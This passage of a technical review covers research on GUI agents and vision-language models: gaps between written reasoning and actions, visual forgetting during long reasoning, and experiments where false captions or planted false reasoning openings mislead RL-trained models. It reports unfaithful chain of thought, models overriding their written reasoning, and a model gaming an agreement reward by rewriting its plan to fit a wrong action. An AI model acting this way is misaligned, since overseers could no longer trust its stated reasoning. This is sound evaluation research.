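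The results give some reason to suspect that the judge may work out some actions itself instead of relying on the agent's reasoning. The largest execution gaps are on CAGUI, a benchmark from the developers of AgentCPM-GUI, the model used as the judge. As an agent, AgentCPM-GUI gets 91.2% of steps right on CAGUI, compared with 61.0% for GUI-Owl-7B. When the judge reads GUI-Owl-7B's reasoning, it arrives at the recorded action 79.9% of the time. Some of that improvement could come from the judge's greater skill with Chinese apps. Dong and colleagues don't report a control in which the judge gets no reasoning, or reasoning from a different step, to show how much it can work out alone.

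The researchers checked the judge against human annotators, using 200 steps from each dataset for three of the agents, or 1,800 samples in all. Two annotators labelled each sample, and the researchers kept it only if both gave the same definite answer. This removed disagreements, faulty recordings and thoughts too incomplete to interpret, leaving 1,431 samples. The judge agreed with the annotators on about 86% of these, ranging from 77% to 94% depending on the agent and dataset.

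That is probably a best case, because the discarded fifth must include many of the hardest samples. The annotators also saw the recorded action while labelling, which may have made them more willing to read that action into a vague thought. The judge's error rate of 6–23% is as large as most of the gaps it is used to measure. For UI-TARS-1.5 on AndroidControl, both gaps are about 5.5% and the judge is wrong about 7% of the time.

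Random errors alone would not produce the main result, though. If an agent's reasoning and actions always agreed and it got 70% of steps right, a judge that mislabeled one thought in ten at random would report a false reasoning gap of 7% and a false execution gap of only 3%. The study mostly found larger execution gaps than reasoning gaps, so either the execution gaps are real or the judge is biased towards reading thoughts as leading to the right action. The judge's error rate in each direction would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only its overall accuracy.

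Random errors by the judge better explain the reverse gap in AgentCPM-GUI. The judge disagreed with the annotators on 23% of that agent's AITZ samples and 17% of its CAGUI samples, about twice the reasoning gaps on those datasets. The evidence that AgentCPM-GUI's actions don't follow its written reasoning is therefore weak.

### Other evidence that thoughts and actions come apart

Two newer studies used other methods and found mismatches between reasoning and action. Qu and colleagues tested whether GUI-Owl-7B's reasoning matched the action it took, whether or not that action was correct. Three larger models each derived an action from the reasoning 32 times, and the majority answer determined whether the step was consistent. Of 10,000 steps, 24.9% counted as inconsistent. The agent was right on 73.7% of the consistent steps and 18.3% of the inconsistent ones.

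Both numbers need a correction. On 648 hand-sorted cases, the vote was right for 84% of the consistent ones and 95% of the inconsistent ones. If those rates hold for the full sample, the true share of inconsistent steps is closer to 12% than 25%. The link with failure is also partly a product of the method, because strong judges that work out the right action themselves will disagree with the agent whenever the agent is wrong.

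The same study has better evidence that reasoning does influence actions. When the researchers fixed one written thought and sampled only the action, the model chose almost the same action every time on most steps, but its actions varied much more when it wrote a new thought for each attempt. Much of the variation must therefore come through the thoughts. On a small number of steps, the actions still varied widely after a fixed thought, so the link is weak there.

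Cai and colleagues used a program to extract the intended action from the text, which avoids relying on a judge that could solve the task itself. Their agent, a Qwen3.5-9B model trained with GRPO, followed its stated plan on 83.7% of the AndroidControl steps that the program could assess. They also collected 23 first steps on which the agent planned correctly but launched an app instead. Given the same screen and its own plan again, it took the right action in 13 of the 23. These cases confirm that the agent can contradict a correct plan, but they don't measure how often it does, because they were selected as failures.

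### Where the gaps may come from, and attempts to close them

Some mismatches between thought and action probably come from the training data. Most recorded phone tasks contain no reasoning, so developers have another model write a thought for each action afterwards. *GUI-Libra* (2026) notes that the recorded coordinates can be wrong, or the added thought can describe a different target from the one in the recording. A model that imitates such examples learns to write a plausible thought and then an action that need not follow from it. GUI-Libra's developers filter these cases out.

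GRPO can add to the problem because its updates usually apply to whole answers: when a correct plan precedes a wrong click, both become less likely. One remedy is to reward agreement directly. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, use the reward

$$r = \lambda R_{\text{action}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{agreement}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between a correct action and one that matches the thought. Their agent's success on screens with hidden or conflicting evidence rose from 13.88% to 80.21%. But they had also trained it directly to stop or go back on such screens, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the agreement reward.

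Cai and colleagues object that a model can earn the reward for agreement by changing its plan to fit a wrong action. For example, a model that clicks "Cancel" by mistake can write that it intends to cancel. Their method changes the training only when the plan matches the recorded action but the agent's action does not. It replaces the advantage $\hat{A}$ with $\max(\hat{A}, 0)$ for the words of the plan, so that the failure can't make the plan less likely. It also trains the model, as in DPO, to prefer the recorded action over the mistaken one after the same reasoning.

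| Training | Plan and action agree (AndroidControl, goal only) | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 83.7% | 70 of 116 |
| With repair of all wrong actions | 80.0% | 71 |
| With repair only after a correct plan | 86.4% | 73 |
| With repair and protection of the plan | 89.7% | 80 |

The full method completed ten more tasks than GRPO alone, and on the desktop benchmark OSWorld it completed 163 of 369 tasks, compared with 151 for GRPO alone. The comparison is fair because all four versions started from the same model and trained on the same 10,000 examples, although AndroidWorld results can shift by several tasks between runs. Versions that agreed with their plans more often were not always more successful. Repairing every wrong action made the agent agree with its plans less often but did not make it worse at its tasks. With step instructions, the version without plan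 protection agreed with its plans slightly more often than the full method, but it got wrong 217 more of the steps that the GRPO agent had got right.

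## Long reasoning and attention to the image

Rewarding an agent for following its plan helps only if the plan describes the screen correctly, and long reasoning may make a correct description less likely. On the altered pictures of animals, logos and flags, accuracy was lower when reasoning was very long, but harder questions may have caused both. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty by stopping the reasoning on the same question at different points.

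### Stopping the reasoning early

The researchers tested three open models with 7 billion parameters: R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. All three had learned to reason through RL, two of them after a round of SFT. The researchers cut the reasoning off at a comma, full stop or line break, added a sentence like "time is up", and had the model answer at once, a method they call early decision. Repeating this at many points gave a curve from 0% of the reasoning (a direct answer) to 100%.

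The four benchmarks were MathVerse (maths problems with diagrams), LogicVista (visual logic), MMStar (questions that need the image) and HallusionBench (illusions and other misleading images). Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off and began to fall. On MMStar and HallusionBench it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which cancelled nearly all the benefit of reasoning.

In one MMStar question, a model had to count the white cats in a photo. It answered six without reasoning and five after full reasoning, but when stopped after describing two cats, it gave the right answer, four. It can't have got four from a written list of two cats, so it either used the image or was lucky.

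### How many errors an early stop recovers

Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 sort Vision-R1's wrong answers by their main cause. They then checked which of them early decision could recover.

| Main cause | Share of all errors | Recoverable, as a share of all errors | Recoverable, as a share of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (misreading the image) | 55.23% | 32.35% | 59% |
| Logic | 33.05% | 8.41% | 25% |
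| Knowledge | 11.72% | 3.78% | 32% |

The table treats 32.35% as a share of all errors, though the paper's wording is ambiguous. One sentence presents the figure as a share of the perception errors, but the introduction says that early decision can fix the majority of those errors, which is true only if 32.35% is a share of all errors ($32.35 / 55.23 \approx 59\%$). Slides by Tian give slightly different figures, 57.19% and 31.87%, but support the same reading. They describe the recoverable part as over half of the perception errors and add up the recoverable shares to get a total for all errors.

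However one interprets it, the number overstates how much stopping earlier would help in practice. An error counts as recoverable if the model gives the right answer at any earlier stopping point, so a model that keeps changing its answer has many chances to be right. HallusionBench's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a single change is enough. This is like reporting pass@k, and a user wouldn't know which stopping point to trust.

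An appendix to the paper gives a stricter count with fixed stops:

| Stop after | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors recovered | 4.5% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 7.6% | 15.4% |

The looser method recovers about 44.5% of errors, so most of that recovery depends on trying many stopping points. Stopping early would also turn some right answers wrong, and neither count subtracts those. If a model gets half its questions wrong, recovering 8.8% of the errors adds 4.4 points before subtracting the answers lost. The accuracy curves include both effects, so the fall of about 2 points is the better measure of the harm.

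Still, perception errors were recoverable more than twice as often as logical ones, which luck alone doesn't easily explain. Some of that difference could come from the benchmarks, since perception errors were most common on MMStar and HallusionBench, where answers may be easier to guess.

### Attention and "visual forgetting"

Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to visual forgetting, meaning that the model relies less and less on the image as its reasoning grows. Their first evidence is the share of attention that each new token gives to the image:

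$$\text{attention ratio}_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j \in V} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}$ is the attention weight in layer $\ell$ from the token at step $t$ to position $j$, $V$ is the set of image positions and $L$ is the number of layers. The paper plots this ratio for Vision-R1 on one randomly chosen MathVerse problem. It falls steeply over 250 tokens, to a level the researchers call negligible.

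Some of this fall is arithmetic, because attention weights sum to 1 and every word the model writes takes a share. Suppose the image has 30 units of raw weight and the question has 70, which gives the image 30%. If the reasoning adds another 100 units, the image's share drops to 15% even though its raw weight hasn't changed. A model may also need the image less once it has written down what the image contains. For example, after copying four numbers from a chart, it can add them without looking at the chart again.

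High attention isn't a reliable sign of usefulness either. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 conversations about images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The study divided each image into 16 regions and measured how much worse later answers became when the model lost access to a region. Regions that got more attention during the first question were, if anything, slightly less useful later (a correlation of −0.10). In 152 of the 200 conversations, the first region got the most attention, and tests with flipped images showed that this peak followed the region's position, not its content. The model's earlier text could also replace the image for facts it had already stated. The study tested successive questions rather than one long chain of reasoning, but the same caution about attention applies.

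Some evidence links low attention to the image with mistakes. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the 30% of words generated with the least attention to the image were markedly more likely to describe things that weren't there. This is a correlation, and a model could attend less to the image and make more errors late in an answer for separate reasons.

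### Showing the image again

A better test of the cause is to restore access to the image and see whether accuracy recovers. Tian and colleagues did this in two ways, each at four roughly evenly spaced points in the reasoning. Visual replay inserts a smaller copy of the image as a new user message, while the focus prompt inserts a sentence such as "I have to look back" into the model's own reasoning.

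The focus prompt and replay both immediately and sharply raised attention to the image and reduced the later decline in accuracy. Replay finished about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning. Across ten benchmarks, VLAA-Thinker rose from 51.7% to 52.3% with the focus prompt and to 53.2% with replay.

The experiment supports a weaker claim than Tian and colleagues' conclusion that forgetting is the fundamental cause of the decline. Vision-R1 gets nearly half of the questions on the four benchmarks wrong, and more than half of those errors are errors of perception, so misread images lower its score by roughly 25 points. Replay recovers only a small part of that loss. Inserting anything also interrupts the reasoning and may prompt the model to check its work. A control with an unrelated image, or with a neutral sentence such as "let me check my arithmetic", would show how much of the gain comes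 from the image itself.

### VAPO: a reward for judging claims about the image

Replay adds computation to every answer, so Tian and colleagues tried to train the problem away. Their method, vision-anchored policy optimization (VAPO), adds a perception reward to GRPO:

1. GPT-5 receives each training image without the question and writes 20 short claims about it, half true and half false. For a photo of a bus, one true claim is that it sits on a black flatbed trailer, and one false claim is that many of its windows are shattered.
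2. The model being trained makes five attempts at the question.
3. Software picks 20 random points in each attempt, which the paper calls anchors. At each one it takes the reasoning up to that point, appends a claim and has the model judge it with a yes or no.
4. The share of correct judgements, weighted towards the later points, becomes the perception reward.

For anchor $k$ at position $a_k$ in an attempt $o$, with claim $c_k$ and correct judgement $l_k$, the score is

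$$s_k = \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_{j \in \{\text{yes},\, \text{no}\}} \pi_\theta(j \mid q, \mathcal{I}, o_{<a_k}, c_k) = l_k\right],$$

where $q$ is the question and $\mathcal{I}$ the image. With $K$ anchors in an attempt of $T$ tokens, the perception reward is

$$R_{\text{perc}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k s_k, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{e^{\beta a_k / T}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{\beta a_m / T}}.$$

Tian and colleagues set $\beta = 1.5$, so a judgement at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The total reward for attempt $i$ is

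$$R_i = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + \gamma \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[R_{\text{acc}} = 1\right] \cdot R_{\text{perc}},$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for a correct answer, $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the reward for the right format and $\gamma = 0.1$. Only correct attempts earn the perception reward. Otherwise a model could collect it by barely reasoning at all, which would leave it little time to forget the image.

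The rest is ordinary GRPO, which turns the rewards $R_i$ into advantages $\hat{A}_i$. For the token at step $t$ of attempt $i$, the quantity to maximise is

$$J_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\right) - \lambda D_{i,t},$$

averaged over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability of a token under the updated model with its probability before the update. $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to move it more than 20% in one step. The last term penalises drift from a reference model.

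The perception reward is much smaller than the reward for a correct answer, but dividing by the standard deviation can make it decisive. Suppose all five attempts are correct, with perception scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Plain GRPO would provide no training signal from this group. Under VAPO the advantages are about +1.12, +1.12, 0, −1.12 and −1.12, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Correctness still dominates when only some attempts are correct. If two attempts are correct with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and three are wrong, the advantages are about +1.26 and +1.19 for the correct ones and −0.82 for the others.

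The update changes the probability of the reasoning and the answer, but not of the yes-or-no judgements, which the model makes separately. So VAPO favours reasoning after which the model can still judge the image correctly.

### Gains and ablations

The main run trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 39,000 examples. VAPO beat Vision-R1, the strongest earlier open model in the comparison, by 2.0 points on six maths benchmarks (51.1% against 49.1%) and by 3.2 on four general ones (63.1% against 59.9%). Because those two models were trained on different data, plain GRPO trained on the same data as VAPO is a cleaner comparison. GRPO averaged 51.5% over all ten benchmarks, and VAPO averaged 55.9%. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, VAPO averaged 68.8% over six benchmarks, against 64.9% for GRPO.

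The researchers also trained variants on 5,000 examples to find out which parts of the method matter. The table gives the average over six benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.0% |
| GRPO, with claims added as ordinary training questions | 49.3% |
| VAPO with 5 anchors | 51.0% |
| VAPO, claims that don't depend on the image | 49.8% |
| VAPO, claims related to the question | 50.6% |
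| VAPO, claims written by the model itself | 51.9% |
| VAPO, anchors only in the first 60% of the reasoning | 51.8% |
| VAPO, anchors only in the last 60% | 52.4% |
| VAPO as designed, with 20 anchors | 52.5% |

The most useful control uses claims that don't depend on the image. These also let the model learn from groups in which every attempt is correct, but they produce less than a quarter of the gain, so the content of the claims matters. GPT-5's knowledge apparently matters less, because claims from the model being trained work nearly as well.

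More anchors helped up to a point. In the full-size runs, 5 anchors gave 53.8%, 10 gave 55.1% and 20 gave 55.9%. Weighting all anchors equally ($\beta = 0$) lowered the result to 53.8%.

### Does VAPO change how the model uses the image?

The model encodes the picture before it writes the first word, and those vectors stay the same however long the reasoning gets. VAPO therefore can't work by stopping the encoder from losing image information during reasoning. If the model does worse later on, the cause must be how its language part uses the vectors. Similarly, with the altered animals, the encoder captured the fifth leg and the information was lost only in the answer.

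The judgements suggest that something like forgetting does occur. Before training with VAPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the claims fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as its reasoning went on. Afterwards it stayed near 90%. Accuracy is better evidence than attention because it measures what the model can still report about the picture. But before VAPO, the model may instead have been bad at switching to a new question in the middle of its reasoning. Asking it at the same points about facts that don't need the image would distinguish between the two explanations.

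Training also directly rewards a high score on claims, but the benchmark gains show that it did more than raise that score. The gains extend to V\*, a test of small details in large images, where VAPO scored 77.9% and Vision-R1 74.1%. Adding visual replay or the focus prompt to the trained model changed its average by no more than 0.2 points, as expected if it no longer needed a reminder to attend to the image.

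Other results fit the forgetting explanation less well. Tian and colleagues write that VAPO is particularly effective on vision-heavy tasks, but they base this on the comparison with Vision-R1. VAPO's average gain over plain GRPO on the same data is 5.0 points on the maths benchmarks and 3.5 on the general ones. When they raised the number of anchors from 1 to 20, answers under 300 tokens gained 4.8 points and longer ones gained 4.5, although a fix for forgetting over long reasoning should help the longer answers more. Anchors confined to the first 60% of the reasoning also kept most of the benefit.

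Rewarding attention to the image directly raised average accuracy only from 51.6% to 51.8%, compared with 56.0% for the perception reward. More attention alone therefore isn't enough to produce VAPO's gains. *Remember-R1* (2026), a later RL method with the same aim, slows the decline in attention without stopping it.

 

The training changes the model's behaviour, and the controls link that change to visual content. Nobody has yet shown that the model's answers depend more on the picture after training. Showing this would require a test that alters the picture, like those with the five-legged animals or the hidden buttons.

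These findings all come from small models whose reasoning averages under 300 tokens. Leading models of late 2026 reason at far greater length, and low or medium reasoning budgets improved GPT-5.6's clicks on PointerBench, so the decline isn't universal.

### Where reasoning helps and hurts

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of task. It tested 14 ordinary models and 8 trained to reason on 12 tasks drawn from 17 datasets. The ordinary models answered each question both directly and with CoT.

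| Task | Average change with CoT |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8% |
| Locating an object from a description | −4.6% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Comparing several images | +4.9% |
| Maths | +6.1% |

On logic and algorithm puzzles, reasoning tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones. This matches the results on web pages, where reasoning helped when there was an intermediate step to write down and tended to hurt when the instruction named the target. In one example, InternVL3-38B had to draw a box around a pink shirt and, after reasoning, drew one from the wearer's head to the bottom of the trousers.

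Most tasks had only 200 questions, so the averages are more reliable than any one model's result. The models are also old, and include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL. The open models trained to reason improved little overall on the versions they started from, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained 24.7% on algorithm puzzles.

Jin and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered the image and where it reconsidered its argument. Reconsidering the argument peaked in the middle, while reconsidering the image declined from start to finish. The paper's title refers to this pattern. But they also told GPT-4.1 to count plain descriptions, such as "There seems to be a red circle next to the box". People solving a geometry problem usually describe the figure before they calculate, so a decline in this measure isn't necessarily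 a fault.

Two other results are harder to explain away. The researchers split maths and logic problems into short sub-questions, and models did about 20% worse on those that needed the image than on those that needed only text. Much of the weakness therefore exists even without long reasoning. When the researchers blurred details that a question depended on, the reasoning models expressed more doubt about the image but still seldom declined to answer, much like the phone agents that clicked where a hidden button had been.

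### Cropping and zooming during reasoning

Some models can crop and enlarge parts of the image while they reason, which puts fresh visual information next to the latest text, as replay does. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested whether six open models use what they get back. They compared direct answers with answers that could use crops, then secretly replaced every crop with one from a random part of the same image. These are the results on V\*:

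| Model | Direct answer | With crops | With random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes and Thyme do about as well with the wrong crops as with the right ones, so the crops add almost nothing to their answers. The last three models do depend on the crops, but their accuracy collapsed partly because they often detected the mismatch and kept requesting new crops until they hit the limit, which Mini-o3 did in 84.8% of runs. Forcing an answer at that point still left accuracy well below the level with real crops.

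Even in models that use their crops, most of the improvement over direct answers came from a minority of runs. In the others, the model already had the right answer before cropping, cropped an irrelevant area, or gained nothing from the crop. Wang and colleagues suspect this happens because RL rewarded only the final answer, so a correct answer earned the same reward whether or not the crop contributed to it. They have not trained a model to test this.

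## Misleading captions and reasoning in models trained by reinforcement learning

Rewarding a model for its final answer may teach it to crop an image without using the crop. It can also let the model's written reasoning become inconsistent with its answers. Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured this inconsistency in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* by adding false sentences to questions about images, and then tried to prevent it through training.

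### One question in six versions

One test image shows an adult monkey with a baby on its back. The question is which way the adult faces from the camera's perspective, and the correct answer is "left". Zhao and colleagues wrote a false caption and a false opening for the model's reasoning, both supporting the answer "right".

| Version | What the model gets besides the image and question |
|---|---|
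| Ordinary | Nothing |
| False caption | A sentence before the question describing the monkey as facing right |
| False caption with disclaimer | The same sentence, then "But I could be wrong" |
| False start | The first lines of its own reasoning, already written, describing the monkey as facing right |
| False start with "but" | The same lines, then "But I think" |
| Reasoning suppressed | Finished reasoning with no content: "Okay let's see. This should be the final answer." |

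The caption seems to come from the user and the false start from the model itself. Agents can encounter both kinds of error, such as a misleading notice on a web page or a mistake in their own earlier reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues made such versions of eight benchmarks. Five cover simple skills such as counting and judging positions, and three are more general. The researchers assume people would not be misled by the false text, but they did not test this.

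### Accuracy with and without reasoning

The five open models in the test are all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each was trained with RL, and at least four were also trained with SFT, so comparing them with the base model doesn't isolate the effect of RL. In the table, the first number for each of these five models is its accuracy with ordinary prompts, and the second is its accuracy with reasoning suppressed.

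| Benchmark | Base model | SpaceR | Video-R1 | Vision-R1 | VLAA-Thinker | ViGoRL-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | 55.3 | 56.7 → 55.3 | 56.6 → 56.8 | 54.2 → 53.7 | 57.6 → 56.4 | 53.3 → 54.6 |
| CV-Bench | 78.6 | 78.1 → 76.8 | 72.7 → 73.0 | 73.8 → 73.2 | 77.0 → 77.5 | 82.3 → 83.8 |
| Spatial-MM, objects | 70.0 | 72.2 → 72.1 | 69.5 → 69.0 | 68.7 → 66.5 | 71.4 → 71.1 | 70.4 → 71.3 |
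| Spatial-MM, several steps | 61.2 | 54.4 → 60.5 | 50.2 → 49.2 | 54.4 → 54.4 | 58.3 → 59.6 | 56.0 → 61.2 |
| WhatsUp | 96.9 | 96.8 → 96.7 | 94.6 → 93.9 | 95.0 → 95.2 | 97.4 → 98.0 | 94.4 → 96.7 |
| MMBench | 86.4 | 86.7 → 86.3 | 85.8 → 85.2 | 82.8 → 85.6 | 86.4 → 86.5 | 80.0 → 81.7 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 43.3 | 41.7 → 42.8 | 39.0 → 36.4 | 47.7 → 51.9 | 43.6 → 37.2 | 44.4 → 48.2 |
| V\* | 78.5 | 59.2 → 62.3 | 54.5 → 48.7 | 80.6 → 78.0 | 63.4 → 63.4 | 77.0 → 79.1 |

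With ordinary prompts, the base model beat the models derived from it in 26 of the 40 comparisons and tied in one. It also had the highest average over the eight benchmarks, 71.3%, compared with 65.3–69.7% for the others. Much of that lead comes from V\*, the test of small details in large images. Without V\*, VLAA-Thinker matches the base model's average.

Suppressing the reasoning raised accuracy in 20 of the 40 comparisons and left it unchanged in two. ViGoRL-Spatial did better without reasoning on all eight benchmarks, by 2.4 points on average, although its training rewards reasoning tied to positions in the image. SpaceR gained 6.2 points without reasoning on the multi-step Spatial-MM questions, which should benefit most from written steps. That set has only about 310 questions, so the gain amounts to 19 more correct answers. Video-R1 lost accuracy on six of the eight benchmarks and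 seems to depend more on its reasoning.

### The effect of false text

Zhao and colleagues found that false captions and false starts both substantially lowered the open models' accuracy, though they plot these results without tabulating them. Models with similar scores on ordinary prompts scored differently when given false starts, and several models nearly collapsed on V\* and MME-RealWorld-Lite.

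Disclaimers helped but rarely restored the original accuracy on the three general benchmarks. After false opening text, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 gave the correct option a probability close to zero. Adding "But I think" restored much of that probability, so the models could still find the right answer but had followed the false text.

To check whether the models were merely unsure, Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option. No model chose it more than 12.3% of the time on average under any condition, and accuracy fell slightly in most cases. They conclude that the text actively misleads the models. But models may also avoid this option because their training never rewarded it, much as GTA1 never learned to decline to click.

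### Judging whether reasoning and answer agree

The researchers call a response faithful if its final answer matches the conclusion of its written reasoning. In one unfaithful response, the model reasoned that a room had one curtain but then chose the correct option, two. The definition doesn't require the reasoning to be true or to have caused the answer.

The main judge was Qwen3-32B, a text-only model that received the question, the reasoning and the answer. Because it couldn't see the image, it had little chance of solving the question itself, as the judge that measured execution gaps in phone agents might have done. Through a loophole in its instructions, a response with no reasoning automatically counts as consistent.

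Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B, repeated the judgements. All three agreed on 89–94% of responses, depending on the benchmark. Agreement is easy when one label is much more common than the other, so the researchers also report Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is the average agreement between pairs of judges and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The judges may still share the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues inspected some judgements themselves but report no accuracy against human labels.

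### Robust answers with unfaithful reasoning

The open models whose accuracy held up best were also the least faithful. In one case, SpaceR received a false start to its reasoning that placed some yellow apples at the top of the picture. It went on to conclude that the apples were at the top, but then gave the correct answer, "bottom right".

The test itself creates some of this trade-off. When a model starts from false text, it can be both accurate and faithful only if it corrects the error in writing, which the open models seldom did. Otherwise it must either follow the false text to a wrong answer or give an answer that contradicts it. But the most robust models were also the least faithful on ordinary prompts, which didn't force this choice.

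The study's *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* adds evidence that some models' answers bypass their reasoning. The researchers tested whether the probability a model gave the correct option on the ordinary prompt predicted whether it would answer the same question correctly after a false start. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right after the false start had a higher probability than one it gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

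| Model | AUROC, false start | AUROC, false caption |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 0.945 | 0.722 |
| Video-R1 | 0.883 | 0.732 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 0.805 | 0.670 |
| Vision-R1 | 0.637 | 0.653 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 0.611 | 0.635 |

After a false start, SpaceR usually gave the same answer it would have given without one. Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker relied more on the text, which made them more faithful but also easier to mislead.

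False captions produced fewer mismatches than false starts did, with about 10–15% of responses correct but unfaithful. When models answered correctly, they mostly described the picture without mentioning the caption. When they answered wrongly, they had usually accepted the caption and reasoned consistently from it.

### Training on answers alone

To see how these habits develop, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves with GRPO, using eight attempts per question. The reward was

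$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer in the required format} \\ 0.1 & \text{wrong answer in the required format} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first run used 32,000 spatial questions from the SAT2 dataset and 15,000 counting questions from Pixmo-Count. The second added 2,100 geometry problems, in the hope that maths would encourage careful reasoning. Accuracy rose during training in both runs, including on questions with false captions and false starts, and adding the geometry problems raised it further on most benchmarks. However, faithfulness generally fell, even on ordinary questions.

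This can happen because of how the model is rewarded. GRPO gives the reasoning and the answer the same advantage, just as it does with a phone agent's thought and click. If the model reasons that the monkey faces right but correctly answers "left", the update makes "left" more likely after that same mistaken reasoning. This trains the model to override what it wrote.

Accuracy can then rise while faithfulness falls. For example, a model whose reasoning is right on 70% of questions, and whose answers always follow its reasoning, is 70% accurate and 100% faithful. If it learns to give the right answer despite wrong reasoning on half of the remaining 30%, it becomes 85% accurate and 85% faithful. Better reasoning would earn the same reward, but it may be harder to learn because the reasoning is much longer than the answer.

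The experiment did not include a copy of the model that received more SFT instead of RL, so the fall in faithfulness may not be specific to RL. Results also varied between runs with different random seeds, sometimes by more than they varied between datasets, so the benefit of the geometry problems is less certain than it appears from the curves.

### Misleading examples and a reward for agreement

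The third run used the same data but added text to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. The text was a true caption, a false caption, a true start or a false start, each added to 10% of the questions. Including true text prevented the model from learning to reject all added text.

This brought the model's accuracy with false captions close to its accuracy on ordinary questions. The model often began with a neutral plan and described the scene from scratch. False starts remained harder than false captions, perhaps because models strongly tend to continue reasoning that has already begun. Faithfulness still drifted downwards, as expected given that the reward had not changed.

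In a further run, without the added text, Zhao and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer only if Qwen3 judged the reasoning consistent with it. This kept reasoning and answers in agreement and, on ordinary questions, generally raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent. But the model came to rely too heavily on misleading text, because the reward for agreement didn't depend on whether the reasoning matched the picture.

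Early attempts to combine the agreement reward with the misleading examples were unstable and often collapsed. One test question asked what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, with a caption that falsely named celery sticks. The model trained with the misleading examples but without the agreement reward described the scene and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both copied the caption and answered "celery sticks". On a yes-or-no question, the same model made a false start, then skipped the reasoning and answered "right".

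Zhao and colleagues suspect that true captions and true starts made copying too rewarding. Half of the added text is true, so a model that always copies it gets a reward of 1 on half of those questions and 0.1 on the rest, or 0.55 on average. Suppose a model that ignores the text is right 70% of the time, but its reasoning agrees with only 60% of those correct answers. Under the answer-only reward, it averages 0.73, which is more than it would get by copying. If a correct answer with inconsistent reasoning gets only the 0.1 for format, the model's average falls to about 0.48, which is less than it would get by copying.

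The judge's loophole may also have contributed, because a response without reasoning could never fail the consistency check if the reward followed the same instructions as the evaluation. The paper describes two cases of collapse but doesn't report how often it occurred. A different balance of examples or a stricter judge might avoid it.

### A fault of open training or a limit of RL?

Zhao and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. False text lowered their accuracy less, disclaimers often brought it almost back to normal, and their answers matched their reasoning much more often. They still made mistakes. Gemini counted four bananas in a picture but answered "zero" because it treated the false caption as a premise of the puzzle. It also invented links to nonexistent images.

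In the paper, the researchers attribute the gap to current open-source RL fine-tuning rather than to an inherent limit of the task. In the abstract of the conference version, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, they attribute it to current RL fine-tuning methods in general. The closed models show that better results are possible, but not that better RL produced them, because their size, data and training are not public and the researchers had no pre-RL versions to compare them with.

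The tests also differed because the researchers could write the first lines of an open model's reasoning but could only instruct a closed model to begin with the false text. These closed models reason before they produce any visible output, so they may have settled on an answer before writing the reasoning that the judge saw, which would make agreement easier.

The trade-off between accuracy and consistency seems to depend on what the reward measures rather than on a limit of RL, and open models provide better evidence for this. The agreement reward prevented the drift in the same 7-billion-parameter model. *GRPO-CARE* (2026) describes a bonus for reasoning that makes the final answer more likely according to a slowly changing copy of the model. Compared with standard GRPO on a video benchmark, this bonus raised accuracy by 6.7% at the hardest level and consistency by 24.5%.

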